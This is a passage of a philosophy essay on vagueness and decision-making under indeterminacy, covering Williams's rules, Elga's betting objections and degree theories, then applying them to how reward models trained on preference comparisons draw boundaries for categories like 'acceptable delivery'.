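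Choosing at random is different from tossing a coin. Someone with two equally good cupcakes just takes one. Tossing a coin gives Alpha an expected score of 55 if she is Omega, compared with 100 for investing, and −95 if she isn't, compared with −90 for rejecting. It is therefore not the best act on any precisification, so Caprice forbids it, even though choosing at random leads to the same acts with the same chances. Williams accepts this result but admits that it is puzzling.

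### How one choice binds the next

Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers her half of her money back if she cancels the contract. With that she could afford a mediocre party, worth 5 points. Cancelling is the better act if she isn't Omega, so Caprice permits it. But she would end up with +5 or −95, whereas rejecting the original offer would have given her +10 or −90, so she would be 5 points worse off whether or not she is Omega. If she chose at random with even chances each time, she would invest and then cancel a quarter of the time.

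Williams avoids the loss by letting each act limit the later ones. When Alpha invests, she sets aside every precisification on which investing was the wrong choice. She is Omega on all the remaining precisifications, so she turns down the broker's second offer.

The same limit applies to moral choices. Williams imagines that Alpha first accepts a holiday that Omega must work to pay for, which is permissible only if Alpha is Omega. Alpha then receives more treats and must decide whether Omega or a stranger, Beta, will work for them. Omega would have to work twice as long and twice as hard as Beta. Choosing Beta is right only if Alpha is *not* Omega. Alpha could defend accepting the holiday or choosing Beta by itself, but there is no precisification on which both are right.

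Binding also predicts that the order of the questions in a sorites paradox affects the answers. Suppose someone asks the dispatcher about every delay from 10 minutes upwards, one minute at a time, and he has just called 19 minutes acceptable. He has ruled out all cut-offs below 19 minutes, and 10/11 of the rest allow a delay of 20, so he will call 20 minutes acceptable with a probability of about 91%. If the questions start at 30 minutes and go down, and he has just called 21 minutes unacceptable, the probability is about 9%. If the first question is about 20 minutes, the probability is 50%.

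This fits the pressure people feel to treat neighbouring cases alike. But when people going through a series of colours finally call one "not red", they tend to go back and relabel the last few "not red" too. Williams acknowledges that his model doesn't obviously accommodate this reversal, since it is designed to keep people consistent.

He offers two accounts of what happens when Alpha sets precisifications aside. On the first, she only keeps a record of how she has acted so that her later acts will fit. On the second, which he calls "mind-making", she makes up her mind. By investing, she comes to believe that she is Omega, though she knows she could just as easily have come to believe the opposite.

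### Elga's objections

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no rule like Caprice can handle a sequence of choices properly. His target is imprecise credence about ordinary facts, but the argument carries over. He describes two bets:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5. Suppose someone's credence in rain covers the whole range from 10% to 80%. Bet A is worth taking if the credence is below 60%, and Bet B if it is above 40%. Caprice therefore lets her refuse Bet A and then refuse Bet B. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person who knew both bets were coming would refuse both. The bettor could avoid this by always betting as if her credence were 45%, the middle of the range, but then there would be little point in having a range.

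Elga also considers letting the first choice bind the second. If a person narrows her credence to fit what she does, then putting on a rain poncho has to make her more confident that it will rain, which is absurd. Keeping her credence and merely planning to take Bet B after refusing Bet A raises a different problem. Sally, who cares only about money, might be offered Bet B after refusing Bet A or by itself. She stands to win and lose the same amounts in both situations, so Elga sees no reason why she may refuse it in one and not in the other. In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) reply that his assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of choices.

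The poncho example is less of a problem for mind-making than it appears. Whether it rains doesn't depend on what anyone is wearing, so a belief about rain should follow the evidence. If there is no fact about whether Alpha is Omega, there is no evidence for her new belief to conflict with. But it is strange that she forms the belief at all when she knows there is no such fact.

Sally's case is harder for the version in which Alpha only keeps a record. Alpha invested the money herself, so she has to refuse the broker's offer to cancel the investment. If a rich aunt had made the investment on Alpha's behalf, Alpha would be free to accept the offer, even though the possible results are the same in both cases.

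The philosopher Sarah Moss, who has criticised Williams's theory, defends a "time-slice" view, on which the rationality of an act depends only on one's state of mind at the time, so an earlier choice is not in itself a reason to stick to it. If Alpha invests, then changes her mind and cancels, she ends up 5 points worse off, but on this view each act could have been rational when she did it. We already judge ordinary changes of mind this way. A student who gives up law for music has wasted a year's fees, but both choices may have been reasonable when she made them. The view is less attractive if Alpha changes her mind every hour and loses points each time, because it does not imply that the pattern as a whole is irrational.

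Mind-making is partly compatible with a time-slice view. If Alpha still believes that she is Omega when the broker comes back, her present belief is a good reason to refuse his offer. The time-slice view is incompatible only with requiring her to keep the belief because she had it earlier.

### Would it be irrational to wait?

Elga put another puzzle to Williams directly. Suppose the broker will pay Alpha a few dollars, worth 1 point, to make her decision in five minutes' time. Waiting looks like free money. But Alpha knows that she will then choose at random, so she expects:

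- if she is Omega: (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 10) + 1 = 56, when investing now would give her 100
- if she is not Omega: (0.5 × −100) + (0.5 × −90) + 1 = −94, when rejecting now would give her −90

Waiting isn't the best act on any precisification, so Caprice forbids it. Yet whichever choice she makes, she would be a point better off if she waited before making it.

Williams agrees that Alpha should wait and looks for a way to allow it. She could decide now what she will do after the five minutes. "Wait, then invest" gives her +101 if she is Omega, and "wait, then reject" gives her −89 if she isn't, so the best option involves waiting in both cases. But a broker could make the later offer depend on any number of strange events, such as a vote at the United Nations, and nobody can plan for all of them.

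He also suggests that Alpha's choice could be permissible if it belongs to an ideal plan covering every possible situation, even if she has never thought of it. Every such plan begins with waiting. This gives the right answer, but it separates what she should do from ordinary reasoning about what she now believes and wants.

Under mind-making, Alpha can still reason in the ordinary way and assume that she will act rationally in five minutes. On precisifications where she is Omega, investing is rational, so she is certain that she will invest, and waiting is worth 101. On the others, she is certain that she will reject, and waiting is worth −89. Waiting is now best on every precisification. The drawback is that on every precisification she is certain about a choice that she knows has a 50% chance of going either way. Williams finds this answer attractive but doesn't want his whole theory to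 depend on it.

### Compromise and caution

If a doctor doesn't know whether a patient is alive, it may make sense to try a cheap, mediocre treatment, which might help and risks less money than an excellent one. Williams thinks the doctor may not do this if it is *indeterminate* whether the patient is alive. The excellent treatment is best if the patient is alive, and no treatment is best if the patient is dead. The mediocre treatment is best in neither case, so the doctor has to choose between the other two options.

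The dispatcher has a similar choice if he can also offer the customer a voucher. The table gives his losses, on some made-up figures.

| | The delay was acceptable | The delay was not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| No refund | 0 | 10 |
| Voucher | 4 | 4 |
| Full refund | 10 | 0 |

Under Caprice, he may give a full refund or nothing, but not a voucher. A degree theorist can instead weight each loss by the degree of truth of its column. For a 20-minute delay, the weighted loss is 5 for a full refund, 5 for nothing and 4 for the voucher, so the voucher is best. The same is true of any delay between 18 and 22 minutes. For shorter delays he should give nothing, and for longer ones a full refund. Someone who believes there is a hidden cut-off, and thinks it equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 and 30 minutes, would do the same.

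A more cautious rule is to judge each act by its result on the worst precisification. The voucher loses at most 4, while each of the other two options can lose 10, so he should give a voucher for every borderline delay. In the Cabinet, Alpha would reject every offer under this rule, because the worst result is −100 if he invests, however large the prize, and −90 if he rejects.

The worst-case rule ignores how many precisifications are bad. A delay of 11 minutes is acceptable under 95% of the cut-offs, but the dispatcher would treat it the same as one of 29 minutes. The rule also requires a sudden change where the borderline cases begin. At 10 minutes he should give the customer nothing, and one second later he should give her a voucher. This is awkward for anyone who thinks the start of the borderline range is itself vague. Randomize avoids the sudden change because the chance of a full refund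 rises from zero only slightly with each second.

The philosopher Isaac Levi combined the two approaches. Roughly, he proposed keeping only the acts that are best on at least one set of credences and values, then choosing the one with the least bad worst case. For the dispatcher, the first step rules out the voucher, and the second leaves a tie between giving a full refund and giving nothing.

It doesn't seem irrational for the dispatcher to offer a voucher. Williams could reply that people who like the compromise have misdescribed what they value. Perhaps they think a customer deserves *something* for a delay that was only doubtfully acceptable. The voucher would then be the right response to a borderline delay rather than a hedge between two other responses, and the table should have a column in which it loses nothing. This reply is plausible for refunds but less so for the patient, because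 doctors don't usually think that a patient who is borderline alive deserves mediocre treatment.

### When "ought" is itself indeterminate

Alpha's problem was about her own interests, but what a person *morally* ought to do can be indeterminate in the same way. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) gives an example in which you told Mary at a party that you would vote for her. You remember every word, but your words were ambiguous and you were rather drunk, so it is a borderline case of a promise. You have since learned that Fred has much better policies. In the example, you ought to vote for Mary if and only if you promised to. This principle doesn't tell you how to vote, because it is indeterminate whether you promised. You need to know what it makes sense to do given that indeterminacy, and Williams calls this the "decision ought".

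Rewording a rule can sometimes remove the indeterminacy. Williams imagines a bower bird that values blue things and can make either one clearly blue object or two borderline ones. If the value of a situation is the number of blue things in it, it is indeterminate which the bird should make. Suppose instead that the value is the number of things in it for which it is *true* that they are blue. If borderline statements are neither true nor false, the two borderline objects count as 0, so the clearly blue one is better. If borderline statements are both true and false, the two objects count as 2, so they are better. A degree theorist can add the degrees, so two objects that are blue to degree 0.6 are worth 1.2 and are better than the clearly blue one, but two that are blue to degree 0.4 are worth only 0.8.

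A delivery company could do something similar by promising a refund for any delay that isn't determinately acceptable. The customer whose delivery was 20 minutes late would then get a refund, though it would still be vague which delays were determinately acceptable. Rewording helps less when the indeterminacy comes from how to weigh different values, as in the choice between the arts charity and the homeless charity.

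For the cases that remain, Williams compares the guidance that three families of views can give.

If there is a hidden fact about whether you promised, you can be uncertain about it as you would be about any other unknown fact. Williamson's version of this view has trouble with moral words because their meaning doesn't seem to shift with slight changes in use. Williams prefers Elizabeth Barnes and Ross Cameron's theory that some indeterminacy is a basic feature of the world. On this theory, people can still be uncertain about indeterminate matters in the ordinary way, as they are about whether floods will stop tomorrow's trains.

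You would still have to decide whether your uncertainty is about the facts or about morality. Suppose one act has a value of 1 if a borderline description fits its outcome and 0 if it doesn't, and another has an expected value of 0.8. If your uncertainty is about the facts, and you think the description is equally likely to fit or not, the first act has an expected value of 0.5 and you should choose the second. But Williams thinks that a person's uncertainty about morality doesn't affect what she ought to do. If your uncertainty is about morality, the first act is worth either 1 or 0 and you can't tell which, so you don't know which act to choose.

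**Revised accounts of truth.** If borderline statements are neither true nor false, then neither "voting for Mary is permissible" nor "voting for Fred is permissible" is true. Advice to do neither would be useless, so Williams suggests that people who hold this view should allow any act unless it is true that the act is impermissible. People who think borderline statements are both true and false should allow any act if it is true that the act is permissible. On both views, you may vote for either Mary or Fred.

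This advice permits too much in another case. Suppose you have promised the bower bird something blue, and you have a blue spoon and a greenish-blue fork. You should obviously bring the spoon, but both views permit you to bring the fork.

Degree theorists can explain why the spoon is better by saying that you should choose the act for which "this is permissible" is most true, since it is completely true of bringing the spoon. But Williams notes that the matching rule for ordinary uncertainty, which is to choose the act most likely to be permissible, is wrong. In a well-known kind of example, a doctor has one drug that will partly cure a patient and two others that she can't tell apart, one of which would cure him completely and the other of which would kill him. She should give the partial cure, though it is certainly not the best of the three drugs. The dispatcher's voucher is like the partial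 cure. If only the best act is permissible, "giving a voucher is permissible" is true to degree 0, so by the degree theorists' rule he should never give one. Yet weighting the losses by degrees of truth made the voucher the best option for a 20-minute delay. So degree theorists can allow compromise only if they apply the degrees to how good each result is, and not to whether each act is permissible.

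On the **mind-making** view, you may choose any act that isn't determinately impermissible. You make up your mind about whether you promised, vote accordingly and treat similar remarks the same way in future. Williams justifies this by arguing that nobody can condemn your vote for Fred while staying neutral on whether you promised. Anyone who blames you has to assume that you did, which is as groundless as your own judgement that you didn't.

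This rule also permits bringing the fork. Williams answers that a good person will still bring the spoon, because that is the only reliable way to do the right thing. He thinks that if she brings the fork, she is at best like an unreliable coffee machine that happens to have made a good cup.

This seems right about the spoon, but it is hard to see why reliability should matter only when one of the options is certain. Suppose the dispatcher must choose between paying a full refund and paying nothing after an 11-minute delay. Refusing the refund is right on 95% of the precisifications and paying it on 5%, and mind-making permits both. If a good person prefers the spoon because it is reliable, she would presumably also prefer to refuse the refund. She would then be comparing shares of precisifications, much as a degree theorist compares degrees of truth.

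## What kind of boundary does a trained reward model have?

Suppose the delivery company stops asking the dispatcher and trains a reward model on its customers' judgements instead. The model scores every delivery, and the company counts a delivery as acceptable if its score is above some cut-off. This gives the company an exact boundary, but it doesn't follow that the word "acceptable" has one.

### How comparisons become a cut-off

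Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two deliveries' scores gives the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. Suppose 88% of raters prefer soup that comes 5 minutes late to soup that comes 20 minutes late. If the two deliveries have equal scores, the average loss is 0.69. A gap of 2 in favor of the earlier soup lowers it to 0.37, but a gap of 4 raises it again to 0.50, because the predicted probability is then too high. The loss is lowest at a gap of about 2, where the predicted probability matches the share of raters who prefer the earlier soup.

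Suppose 73% of raters also prefer the 20-minute delivery to one 35 minutes late, which implies a score gap of about 1. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 fit both results, and so do 103, 101 and 100. With the first set of scores, a cut-off at 2 accepts only the 5-minute delivery, while a cut-off at 0.5 also accepts the 20-minute delivery. Both cut-offs fit the comparisons equally well.

Raters also normally compare answers to the same prompt. If customers compare soup only with soup and wardrobes only with wardrobes, the company could add 50 to every wardrobe's score without changing any predictions. A cut-off that works for soup might then accept every wardrobe, however late. For reasons like this, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a reward model on new comparisons and on how it behaves in use.

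Developers still have to choose where zero falls on the scale. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, describes a common approach: adding a small penalty during training on the sum of the two scores in each comparison, which keeps scores centred around zero. Without this penalty, the scores of retrained models can differ by arbitrary constants, making the models look more uncertain than they are. But a score of zero then means something like "average for the training data", which could be well above or below "good enough".

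Rho and Lee's option to reject every answer gives a score of zero a clearer meaning, which is that raters are equally likely to accept or reject the answer. But rebalancing the data changes what zero means. Suppose raters accept 80% of deliveries, and a researcher rebalances the data so that half the examples are rejections. By Rho and Lee's formula, every score falls by ln 4, or about 1.39. The score of a delivery that 70% of raters would accept drops from 0.85 to −0.54, so the model now classifies it as unacceptable. Rho and Lee advise against rebalancing for this reason.

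*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether there is a true numerical reward beyond the ranking, if we can reach rewards only through comparisons. One reply is that the share of raters who prefer an option gives more information than a ranking, since 88% is a bigger majority than 73%. But turning those shares into gaps between rewards requires an assumption about the shape of the noise. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that 95% of raters will prefer the 5-minute delivery to the 35-minute one. If the noise instead follows a bell curve, the prediction is 96%, and it would take well over a thousand votes on that one pair to tell which prediction is right.

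### Is there a true reward behind the noise?

Machine-learning researchers usually divide uncertainty into two parts. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data or a better model would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty is the variation that remains however much data anyone collects. For a choice between two answers, we can estimate both parts by training several models. If p is the probability each model gives to answer A winning, then

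total variance = variance of p across the models + average of p × (1 − p)

The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. Suppose two models both output 0.5, predicting that raters are evenly split. The epistemic part is then 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If one model outputs 0.1 and the other 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of that total is epistemic.

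*RewardUQ* states the assumption behind the usual version of this split, which is that the raters' labels are noisy, like tosses of a weighted coin, but the reward function that sets the weights is deterministic. Under this assumption, all uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic.

This assumption resembles epistemicism in holding that there is one exact truth and we are ignorant of it. But it is about scores, and someone could accept it without thinking that any score marks the start of "acceptable". It has stronger implications for "better", because it implies that, of any two answers, either one has the higher reward or they are exactly equal. That rules out Chang's view that two options can be on a par and Broome's view that it can be indeterminate which is better.

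Our ignorance is also of a different kind. Williamson thinks we could never find out where a vague word's cut-off is, whatever evidence we had, whereas we could gradually learn the gaps between rewards by collecting more comparisons. Comparisons would leave open only the constant that anyone can add to every score, and it would be strange to think there is a hidden fact about that. Field gives a similar example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. A community cut off from ours invents complex numbers and calls the two square roots of −1 "/" and "\". Nothing could make one of these, rather than the other, the right translation of our "i", because i and −i have exactly the same mathematical properties. Field thinks it would clearly be a mistake to call this a limit on our knowledge. It would be the same mistake to wonder whether the true scores are 3, 1 and 0 or 103, 101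 and 100.

The assumption may also be just a convenient way to summarise how often raters choose each answer. *RewardUQ* tests models by how well they predict preferences, and a model can do well on those tests even if the reward function describes nothing beyond the raters' habits.

Epistemicism about "acceptable" also requires the true reward to have a true cut-off. Rho and Lee come close to this when they write that an answer's ideal label would depend on whether its true reward is above zero. But they take the true reward to represent the average preference of a population of raters, which we could find out with a large enough survey. Their boundary is therefore much more like Borel's share of speakers than like Williamson's hidden line.

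The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty has no obvious place for indeterminacy. If there is no fact about whether a 20-minute delay is acceptable, more data won't supply one, so the uncertainty isn't epistemic. It needn't involve random variation either, because a customer might decline to answer every time. But raters normally have to choose, so their hesitation produces inconsistent labels, which the model treats as aleatoric uncertainty, like any other source of split votes.

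### Models that predict a spread

A Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement in only one way, by moving two scores closer together. A 60–40 vote becomes a gap of about 0.4, whether the raters found the two answers nearly equal or felt strongly in opposite directions. Some reward models therefore predict two numbers for each answer: an average reward r and a spread s. The probability that A beats B is then

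Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. According to *RewardUQ*, the extra noise flattens the curve that links score gaps to probabilities, so with enough noise every prediction approaches 0.5.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone can't determine both the average and the spread. Suppose A has an average of 1 and a spread of 0.6, and B has an average of 0 and a spread of 0.8. The formula gives A an 84% chance of winning. If we double all four numbers, or add 100 to both averages, the chance is still 84%. A model's spread may therefore be large even though no comparison has shown that opinions are divided.

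They solve the problem with two extra labels for each answer, which say whether its quality is above a low threshold and above a high one. If z₁ and z₂ are the bell-curve positions that match the shares above the low and high thresholds, then

s = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = low threshold + s × z₁

For example, with thresholds at 0 and 1, an answer that is above the low threshold 84% of the time and above the high one 50% of the time has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. If it is above the low threshold 98% of the time instead, the average is still 1 but the spread is about 0.5.

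The labels helped in the experiments. On one set of training data, accuracy on the standard benchmark RewardBench was 72% for the Bradley–Terry model, 73% for a model that predicted a spread without the extra labels, and between 78% and 82% for the versions that used them. But on a second benchmark, the version with labels from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58%, compared with 59% for Bradley–Terry. Some of the improvement may also come from the information in the labels. Other reward models and language models produced them, so the new models were learning from stronger judges as well as from the raters.

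The researchers chose the two exact thresholds by taking fixed percentiles of those judges' scores. The proof shows that the average and spread have definite values once two thresholds are set, but not that "good" or "acceptable" had an exact boundary before then.

The spread also has more than one interpretation. Fang and colleagues suppose that an answer's quality varies and the threshold is fixed. But we get exactly the same probability if the quality is fixed at r and the threshold varies, with a bell curve of spread s around its usual position. This second interpretation uses a distribution over thresholds, as Lassiter and Goodman's account of "tall" does. So even if a model recovers s perfectly, we can't tell from s whether the raters disagree about the answer or about the standard.

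### The model's line and the concept's line

Once training has finished and the company has picked a cut-off, the model has an exact boundary between the deliveries it accepts and those it rejects. This boundary is easier to find than the epistemicist's. If scores fall steadily as delays get longer and the boundary lies between 10 and 30 minutes, an engineer could test a delay of 20 minutes, then 15 or 25, and keep halving the range. Eleven trials would be enough to find the boundary to the second. If scores don't fall steadily, there may be several boundaries, but she could find those too.

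A model that reports probabilities also has an exact boundary. It might give a 20-minute delay exactly a 53% chance of being acceptable, and some other delay exactly 50%. Sainsbury objects that degrees of truth replace one exact line with infinitely many, and the same objection applies to these probabilities.

None of this is evidence that customers' use of "acceptable" has a boundary. A computer program that sorts people into tall and not tall has to switch at some height, whether or not "tall" has a cut-off.

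Developers test their reward models on new human judgements, count the mistakes and retrain them, so they must think a model is supposed to match something outside itself. It therefore makes sense to say that the model has put a 2-minute delay on the wrong side of the line. Whether it could also be wrong about a delay of 19 minutes 50 seconds depends on whether the concept has a line there to match. The company could instead decide that "acceptable" will mean "above the cut-off", much as one might define a "child" as anyone under eighteen. There would then be nothing further to ask about the 20-minute delay, but the model could never be wrong.

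### Retrained models that disagree

If the company trains ten models on the same data, changing only the random starting values, their boundaries will probably differ. Suppose the longest delays they accept are 11, 13, 15, and so on up to 29 minutes. Then five of the ten accept a delay of 20 minutes.

Researchers have found this kind of disagreement in many systems. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that one training procedure can produce many models that do about equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in new conditions. Statisticians call such a collection a Rashomon set, as *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) explains. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data and found that they disagreed on unfamiliar data, especially if their underlying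 language models had also started from different random values.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) measured the disagreement directly. They partly trained one reward model on about 50,000 comparisons, froze everything except its final layer, and trained ten versions of that layer. On four sets of test questions, the variance of the ten scores for the same answer averaged more than 4. The score gaps between good and bad answers also varied a lot, so the models didn't differ only by a constant added to every score. But two models that give gaps of 2 and 6 still agree about which answer is better, so we can't tell from this result how often the models picked different winners.

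Five of the ten models accept the 20-minute delay, which can be interpreted in at least two ways. A Bayesian would like to treat the models as samples from a posterior, the distribution of beliefs after learning from the data. Each model is then a guess at the true reward function, and the delay has about a 50% chance of being acceptable. Alternatively, each model could be a precisification of "acceptable". The delay is then a borderline case, and no model is closer to the truth about it than the others.

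Most work on reward models takes the Bayesian view. Banerjee and colleagues assume that each score is the true reward plus random error. They needed a true reward to test their method, so in one experiment they used a different reward model as the true reward. In another, they asked language models to estimate the range of ratings a diverse population would give a text's aesthetic value. The instructions said there were "no right or wrong answers", but they then defined the true reward as the middle of the range. This is convenient for testing a method, but the true value comes from the set-up, not from the texts.

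*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a collection of reward functions as uncertainty about the true one. Its training method produces each function's favoured answers in proportion to that function's weight. This makes sense for someone who is unsure of the right answer and has several attempts. With only one attempt, a Bayesian would normally give the answer with the best average score. Choosing in proportion to the weights would then look more like Williams's rule Randomize, which he designed for cases where there is no fact to be unsure about.

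A collection of models can also represent different people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains eight reward models together so that the share of models that rank an answer higher matches the share of raters who prefer it. The models in each group ranked answers differently. If five of ten such models rate the delay as acceptable, the customers probably disagree about it, and we don't need to assume that any one model is correct.

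### Combining the models' verdicts

If the models are precisifications, we need a rule for combining their verdicts into an overall one. In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) study such rules with methods that social scientists developed for combining the judgements of courts and committees.

Majority voting among models can lead to contradictions. Suppose the first of three models accepts both the timing of a delivery and the state of the box, the second accepts only the timing, and the third accepts only the state of the box. Two models accept the timing and two accept the state of the box, but only one accepts both. By majority vote, the timing is acceptable and the state of the box is acceptable, but it is false that both are.

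List and colleagues prove that supervaluation is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- It works for any set of consistent verdicts.
- Whatever follows logically from true statements is also true.
- If all the models agree about everything, their shared view stands.
- The verdict on a statement depends only on what each model says about that statement.
- Every model can make a difference to the result in some situation.

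If we also want every statement to be either true or false, we have to give up at least one of the conditions. Giving up the last condition leaves only rules on which a single model determines whether each statement is true. List and colleagues represent epistemicism this way, on which one way of drawing the line is correct though we may not know which. It's strange to believe that one of ten models is correct when they differ only in their random starting values, since nothing about a starting value could make its model the right one. A Bayesian needn't believe this, because the true reward function may not be among the ten.

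Developers often avoid the problem by averaging the models' scores, which uses more information than their yes-or-no verdicts. But the average is also a scoring function, so applying a cut-off to it gives one exact boundary. The output then no longer shows that the models disagreed, even though no one has decided what the disagreement meant.

### Samples or precisifications?

An accurate model can still fail to be a permissible precisification. It might be right about nearly every delivery in the test data, yet accept a 22-minute delay and reject an 18-minute delay in an otherwise identical delivery. That breaks one of Fine's penumbral connections, so no permissible way of using "acceptable" could match the model. The company would have to remove such models before treating the rest as precisifications. It would also have to decide how accurate a model must be to count, which is the supervaluationist's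 problem of where the permissible cut-offs end.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) makes the related point that disagreement among equally good models shows whether a prediction could easily have been different, not whether it is correct. All ten models might wrongly reject a clearly acceptable delivery, or they might disagree about one even though there is a correct answer. A large number of equally good models also doesn't mean that there are many borderline cases. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), which studies predictions of whether prisoners will reoffend, points out that the models may still agree about nearly everyone.

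The Bayesian interpretation has problems too. The share of models that accept a delay is a good estimate of a credence only if training picks models in proportion to how probable they are given the data, and changing the random starting values doesn't guarantee this. The models can also share mistakes. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides a language model's avoidable error into a part that shows up as disagreement between models and a part that doesn't, which includes any error they have in common. In its figures for several families of public models, making the models ten times larger reduces the first part by roughly 24% to 37% and the second by roughly 42% to 53%. So larger models disagree less, but their disagreement reflects a larger share of the avoidable error that remains. The paper also reports that models which split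 off late from the same training run disagree less. This suggests that Banerjee's ten models, which share everything but the final layer, may understate the real range.

If reward models still disagree after training on much more data, that isn't good evidence that a category is vague. Samples from a posterior should normally come to agree as data accumulates, while precisifications could go on disagreeing forever, but the training process could also cause lasting disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models to predict the next character of ordinary text and found that, beyond a moderate amount of training data, adding more hardly changed how much the models disagreed. That disagreement may have come from the training process, and the same could be true of reward models.

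It seems best to treat retrained models as a rough guide to which questions the data and training leave open. Whether those questions have answers must depend on something else.

### "Heavier than" before Newton

Field gives an example of a whole community leaving such a question open. Before Newton, physicists didn't distinguish an object's mass from its weight, the force with which gravity pulls on it. They used "heavier than" almost entirely for things on the surface of the Earth, where the object with more mass also weighs more. But a 10 kg rock on the Moon has twice the mass of a 5 kg rock on the Earth and only about a third of the weight. The way people used the word before Newton didn't settle whether the Moon rock was "heavier".

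Field thinks there is no determinate answer to whether "heavier" stood for having more mass or having more weight before Newton. Some of what people said may fit mass slightly better and some may fit weight, but probably neither fits better overall, and no third relation fits better than both. We also can't say that the word stood for nothing, because then nobody before Newton ever said anything true in calling one thing heavier than another. Field concludes that the word "sort of stood for" each relation. If one object has both more mass and more weight than another, it is determinately heavier. The question is open only when it has more of one but not the other.

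An epistemicist has to say that there was a hidden fact about which of the two the word meant. Field finds this as hard to believe as a hidden fact about whether Joe is rich. He also suggests that the same thing can happen again. Einstein in effect discovered that "more massive" was itself indeterminate between two quantities that are nearly equal at everyday speeds. People can use a word for centuries without noticing that its meaning is indeterminate.

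Training data can have the same gap. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that learns to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model can fit this data perfectly using only colour, and may then score a small red box above a large blue one.

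This can also happen in widely used data. HH-RLHF is a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. According to *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025), the type of prompt in it perfectly predicts whether the user's objective was helpfulness or harmlessness. A reward model trained on it therefore has no examples of answers judged for helpfulness on the type of prompt that goes with harmlessness, or the reverse.

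The robot's data can't show whether size or colour matters, but the person who wants somewhere to put the toys knows which one does. Hwang and colleagues therefore ask people to give a reason with each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". Their method splits the model's internal representation of each option into a part that matches the stated reason and a part that doesn't, and trains the model to explain the choice using the first part. They report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of other methods when the misleading features change.

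Nobody before Newton could have helped in this way, because they didn't distinguish mass from weight. So when two features always go together in the training data, we need to know whether the people who supplied the data had already distinguished them. Suppose all the late soup in the company's data was also cold, and then a new insulated bag keeps soup hot for an hour. Some customers will say at once that they only ever minded the cold. Their standard was already complete, and the data didn't capture all of it. Others may never have thought about it. If we ask them, they will probably answer, but they may be making up their minds on the spot. A physicist from before Newton might also have chosen mass once somebody explained the difference, but it wouldn't follow that he had meant mass all along.

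### Could natural categories or the designers' intentions decide?

Someone could resist this conclusion by arguing that such words and trained categories work as "water" does, and refer to whatever natural category best fits their use. They might say that mass is more fundamental than weight, so "heavier" meant "more massive" even before Newton.

Which features a machine-learning system relies on depends on its design, so it may not find such categories by itself. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares two kinds of classifier on the same artificial data. A generative classifier learns what the members of each class look like, while a discriminative one learns only how to tell the classes apart. The two relied on different features, and which did better depended on factors such as how noisy the features were. The generative classifier relied most on the features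 that were most consistently predictive, so when the researchers made the important feature less reliable, it relied more on the misleading ones.

A defender of natural categories can reasonably say that the naturalness of water, and perhaps of mass, is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on how easily a classifier learns the category. The same claim is much less plausible for "acceptable". Lateness and temperature are both physical quantities, but physics doesn't determine which of them a customer should care about. A moral realist might say that a moral fact determines this, but then the answer comes from morality and not from the clusters in the data.

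The designers' intentions are a more promising way to settle such questions. If the company meant the model to protect customers from cold food, then a model that rejects hot soup for being late has made a mistake, even if the training data allows it. Written intentions can also change what a model learns. Anthropic describes an experiment in which two language models were trained on different documents about how they should behave. One set explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and the other by pro-American values. Both models then had identical training on those preferences, and each generalised towards the value in its own documents. Although the experiment didn't use reward models, it suggests that a stated purpose can settle questions that the training examples leave open.

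This works only when the designers had a purpose that covers the case. They may have written "reject unacceptable deliveries" without thinking about soup that is late but hot, just as physicists before Newton never thought about rocks on the Moon. Different designers may also have had different purposes. Even a clear purpose usually has a vague boundary. If the company meant to protect customers from cold soup, it probably didn't have an exact temperature in mind. An engineer who sets the cutoff at 60 °C is therefore making a decision, and a colleague who chose 59 °C wouldn't have misread the company's intentions.

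## Can ratings show whether a category is vague or only uncertain?

A reward model learns about "acceptable" from people's ratings, so the ratings themselves may be a better place to look for a missing boundary. Suppose the delivery company asks 100 raters whether a 20-minute delay was acceptable. Fifty say yes and fifty say no. This could happen in several ways:

- Some raters are careless and click without reading the question.
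- The raters belong to two camps. Half are sure that the delay was acceptable and half are sure that it wasn't.
- They understood the question differently. Half imagined hot soup and half imagined a wardrobe.
- They all see the delay as a borderline case, and they pick an answer because the form requires one.

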